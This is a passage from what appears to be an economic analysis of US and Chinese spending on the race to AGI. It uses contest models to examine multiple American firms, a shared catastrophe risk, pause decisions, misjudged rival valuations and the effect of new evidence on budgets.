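Treating the firms as four equals is a simplification, but allowing for inequality between them changes little. In the second quarter Amazon accounted for 35 per cent of the capex of the four largest American spenders. If that share held for the whole $840 billion, Amazon's implied valuation would be $1.46 trillion and the others' would average $1.28 trillion. A bigger problem is that cloud companies build data centres for laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company that pays for a building may not be the one racing. The model also gives any firm that spends even $1 billion on the race a valuation above $1.06 trillion, which is hard to believe for a small start-up.

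A company's valuation also isn't a country's. The $1.32 trillion is what one firm expects to gain for itself, without the benefits to its customers or to national security. A firm might care, too, which country wins. Suppose each American firm regards a win by another American firm as worth some fraction of a win of its own:

| Worth of another American firm's win | Implied American valuation | Ratio to China's |
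|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.3tn | 1.0 |
| Half | $2.1tn | 1.6 |
| Nine-tenths | $4.0tn | 3.0 |
| As much as its own | $5.1tn | 3.8 |

The bottom row shows the two-country model, which is accurate only if Google would be as happy for OpenAI to win as to win itself.

American companies don't behave that way. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources from planned products to catching up. The economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci describe fierce competition in AI, and the seven companies they give as examples are all American. OpenAI also warns about China, but a company that wants help from Washington has a reason to.

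This evidence comes from product decisions and public statements, and the budgets are harder to interpret. Modelling America as four firms does not solve the earlier puzzle, because matching Capital Group's figures still requires every player's valuation to nearly double between 2025 and 2026.

The new American chip rule may provide a better test. If it cuts China's spending by a third, the model with four American firms predicts that they would raise theirs to $891 billion, because each would face weaker competition. The model that treats America as a single competitor predicts a cut to $719 billion. Moody's forecast of nearly $1 trillion for 2027 is closer to the four-firm prediction. But American spending may rise anyway as customers want more computing, so a rise would only weakly support the four-firm model. A fall that matched China's would be fairly strong evidence against it.

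### A danger to everyone

None of the contests above includes the chance that AGI is a disaster for both sides. If the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whoever wins, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use, the prize is worth 15 per cent less to each side. In the baseline, American spending then falls from $953 billion to $810 billion and Chinese spending from $231 billion to $196 billion, so the ratio of American to Chinese spending stays at 4.1.

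This calculation leaves out the cost of the catastrophe because each side bears that cost whatever it spends. If the cost to each side were $10 trillion (an invented figure), each side's expected loss from the catastrophe would be $1.5 trillion. The United States would still expect to come out $1.8 trillion ahead, while China would expect to lose $1.45 trillion overall. China would still spend its $196 billion, because it would expect to lose $1.5 trillion if it spent nothing.

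Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar trap among firms once there are enough competitors. As more firms enter, each moves resources from safety to speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises until reaching AGI has negative expected value for a firm. With made-up figures, if a safe win is worth $1 trillion to a firm and a catastrophe costs it $4 trillion, the expected value turns negative when the chance of catastrophe passes 20 per cent.

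Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that firms race despite the danger because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. That explains why a company might invest in something it fears, but not how much it would invest. In this model, the industry's total resources are fixed, and competition changes only how firms divide them. Two industries with identical capex could therefore be running very different risks.

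Tan reaches a harsher conclusion for states, because in his model the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. The first state to deploy AGI pays a fixed cost and takes the prize if the AGI is safe. To use invented figures, if deployment costs $1 trillion, the chance of safety is 85 per cent, a catastrophe costs each state $10 trillion and the loser gets nothing, a state would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than $1.18 trillion. But deployment has a positive expected value only above $2.94 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

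Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the upper figure to $4.71 trillion but leaves the lower one unchanged, so this widens the region without deterring anyone. Sharing the prize does deter the racers, since giving the follower a quarter of it doubles the lower figure to $2.35 trillion.

These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't. If both would wait, the alternative to deploying is a world without AGI for now, and the danger no longer cancels out. Tan defends the assumption by saying he describes a race already under way, unlike RAND's model, where the shared harm from rushing can still hold countries back at the start. He also models only the decision of when to deploy, with the cost already fixed, so like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues he makes no prediction about budgets.

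Roussel and colleagues argue that pausing can be in a state's own interest. In their model, a state that pauses makes its AGI completely safe but loses speed. It can still win, so a pause by the leader makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether states pause depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In one case, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both sides behave alike (about the American chance in the baseline), the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 3.1 times as bad. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

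If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the two thresholds fall to about 1.8 and 1.9. The follower's share therefore makes stopping easier, as well as reducing spending in the lottery contest. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a pause harder to sustain, though their model has only two. Their states can only race or pause, so a country that spends $220 billion is modelled the same way as one that spends $840 billion.

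Budgets do respond to the size of the danger if spending makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose each extra trillion dollars of spending, by either side, adds 2 percentage points to the risk, and a catastrophe would cost each side $20 trillion (invented figures). Every dollar a country spends then costs it an extra 40 cents in expected harm, which has the same effect as costlier finance. If both sides take the harm into account, both budgets fall by 29 per cent, ignoring the slightly smaller chance of enjoying the prize. If only China does, the ratio of American to Chinese spending rises from 4.1 to 5.8. A cautious China that was just as optimistic about AGI's benefits would therefore spend like a sceptical one.

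Disagreement about who is safer has a similar effect. Suppose both sides value a safe win at $2 trillion and think their own AGI would be safe with 85 per cent probability. China thinks an American AGI would be equally safe, but Americans think a Chinese AGI would be safe with only 80 per cent probability. With the same $20 trillion catastrophe, winning is worth $1.7 trillion to China but $2.7 trillion to the United States, because an American win would also avoid the extra risk Americans see in a Chinese AGI. The lottery contest then gives a spending ratio of 1.6. If China also thought an American AGI would be safe with only 80 per cent probability, both sides would spend more and the ratio would be 1.

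### Misjudging the rival

In the models so far, each side knows how much the other values the prize. Gallice (2017) writes in *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information* that early work on unequal valuations, including Stein's, assumed this, but that private valuations seem more realistic in many applications. His example is research spending, where competitors may judge a patent's potential from different information or with different scenarios in mind.

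If Americans in the two-country baseline think China's valuation is twice what it really is, they expect a tougher opponent and spend $1.33 trillion instead of $953 billion. If China foresees this mistake, its best budget falls from $231 billion to $67 billion. America then spends about 20 times as much as China, although its valuation is still only 4.1 times China's. An analyst who inferred beliefs from those budgets would get China's valuation right but would put the American one at $29 trillion, nearly five times too high, mistaking American fear of China for faith in AGI.

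The opposite mistake is also possible. If Chinese officials dismiss American forecasts as marketing and think the Americans value the prize half as much as they actually do, they will expect a weaker opponent. China then spends $324 billion instead of $231 billion.

Mistakes like these shouldn't last, because listed companies publish their capex every quarter, but spending could swing as the mistakes are corrected. If each year were a separate race and America based its budget on China's from the year before, American spending would go from $1.33 trillion to $570 billion, then $1.10 trillion, then $848 billion, before settling near $953 billion. The big American companies' spending has shown no such swings, which is one more sign that they don't base it on China's.

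A side may also be aware that it doesn't know the other's valuation. Suppose Americans think China is equally likely to be sceptical, with the baseline valuation, or to share their own valuation, and China knows that they are unsure. The United States then spends $1.10 trillion, compared with $953 billion if it knew China was sceptical and $1.52 trillion if it knew China shared its valuation. A sceptical China spends $173 billion. The ratio of American to Chinese spending is then 6.3, close to several of the estimates for 2026, with no change in either side's beliefs about AGI.

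American spending in this example is below the midpoint of the two certain cases. *Rent Seeking with Private Values* shows a related general result, that contestants who know only their own valuations bid less aggressively when the possible valuations are more spread out. On average, they are as well off as if all valuations were public, so neither side gains from a general policy of secrecy. These results apply to players who look alike before they learn their valuations, which the United States and China do not.

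If the race is dangerous, uncertainty about whether a rival will stop matters more than uncertainty about its valuation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Disaster becomes more likely as the leading technology advances, and it ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both will stop by the point where another month's work brings a percentage chance of disaster greater than the percentage it would add to a firm's profits if its rival stood still.

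If firms are slow to notice when a rival stops, a firm gains little by stopping because its rival may keep racing for a long time. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When this suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or never, and faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

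They quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Because of this doubt, people who would prefer to stop would keep spending for years. The model can't predict how much they would spend each year, because it holds the firms' speed fixed.

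### When new evidence arrives

Suppose an American laboratory meets Altman's target of an automated AI researcher in 2028, and both sides think this was twice as likely if AGI is coming than if it isn't. The baseline American probability of AGI rises from 50 to 67 per cent and the Chinese one from 20 to 33 per cent. If the dates stay the same, American spending rises by about half and Chinese spending by nearly 90 per cent, so the ratio of American to Chinese spending falls from 4.1 to 3.3.

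If the target is missed, and both sides think a miss was twice as likely in a world without AGI, the probabilities fall to 33 and 11 per cent. Both countries spend less, but China cuts back more, so the ratio rises to 4.9. Good news about AI therefore lowers the ratio and bad news raises it, even when both sides interpret the news in the same way. A modeller who saw the ratio fall might wrongly conclude that the two countries had changed their minds about each other, or that China had found more chips.

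The model assumes that China learns nothing from American spending, but a Chinese planner might reasonably wonder whether companies that invest $840 billion know something China doesn't. Going by the baseline's percentage responses, if China raised its own valuation by more than about 0.38 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in America's, the discouragement effect would reverse and China would spend more when America became more optimistic.

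Of the three main predictions of the lottery contest, this effect is the most robust to changes in the model, and the American response to Chinese beliefs is the least robust. The table omits the models by Tan, Roussel and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh because they don't predict budgets.

| Change to the two-country lottery contest | Does the spending ratio equal the valuation ratio? | Does American optimism reduce Chinese spending? | Does Chinese optimism raise American spending? |
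|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | Yes, on average | Yes, more strongly | Yes |
| Several American firms | No | Yes, more strongly | No, it lowers it |
| A danger that is the same whoever wins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreement about who is safer | Yes, but the valuations include fear of the rival | Yes | Yes |
| Americans misjudge China's valuation | No | Yes | Only if Americans notice it |
| China learns from American optimism | Yes | Only if it learns little | Yes |
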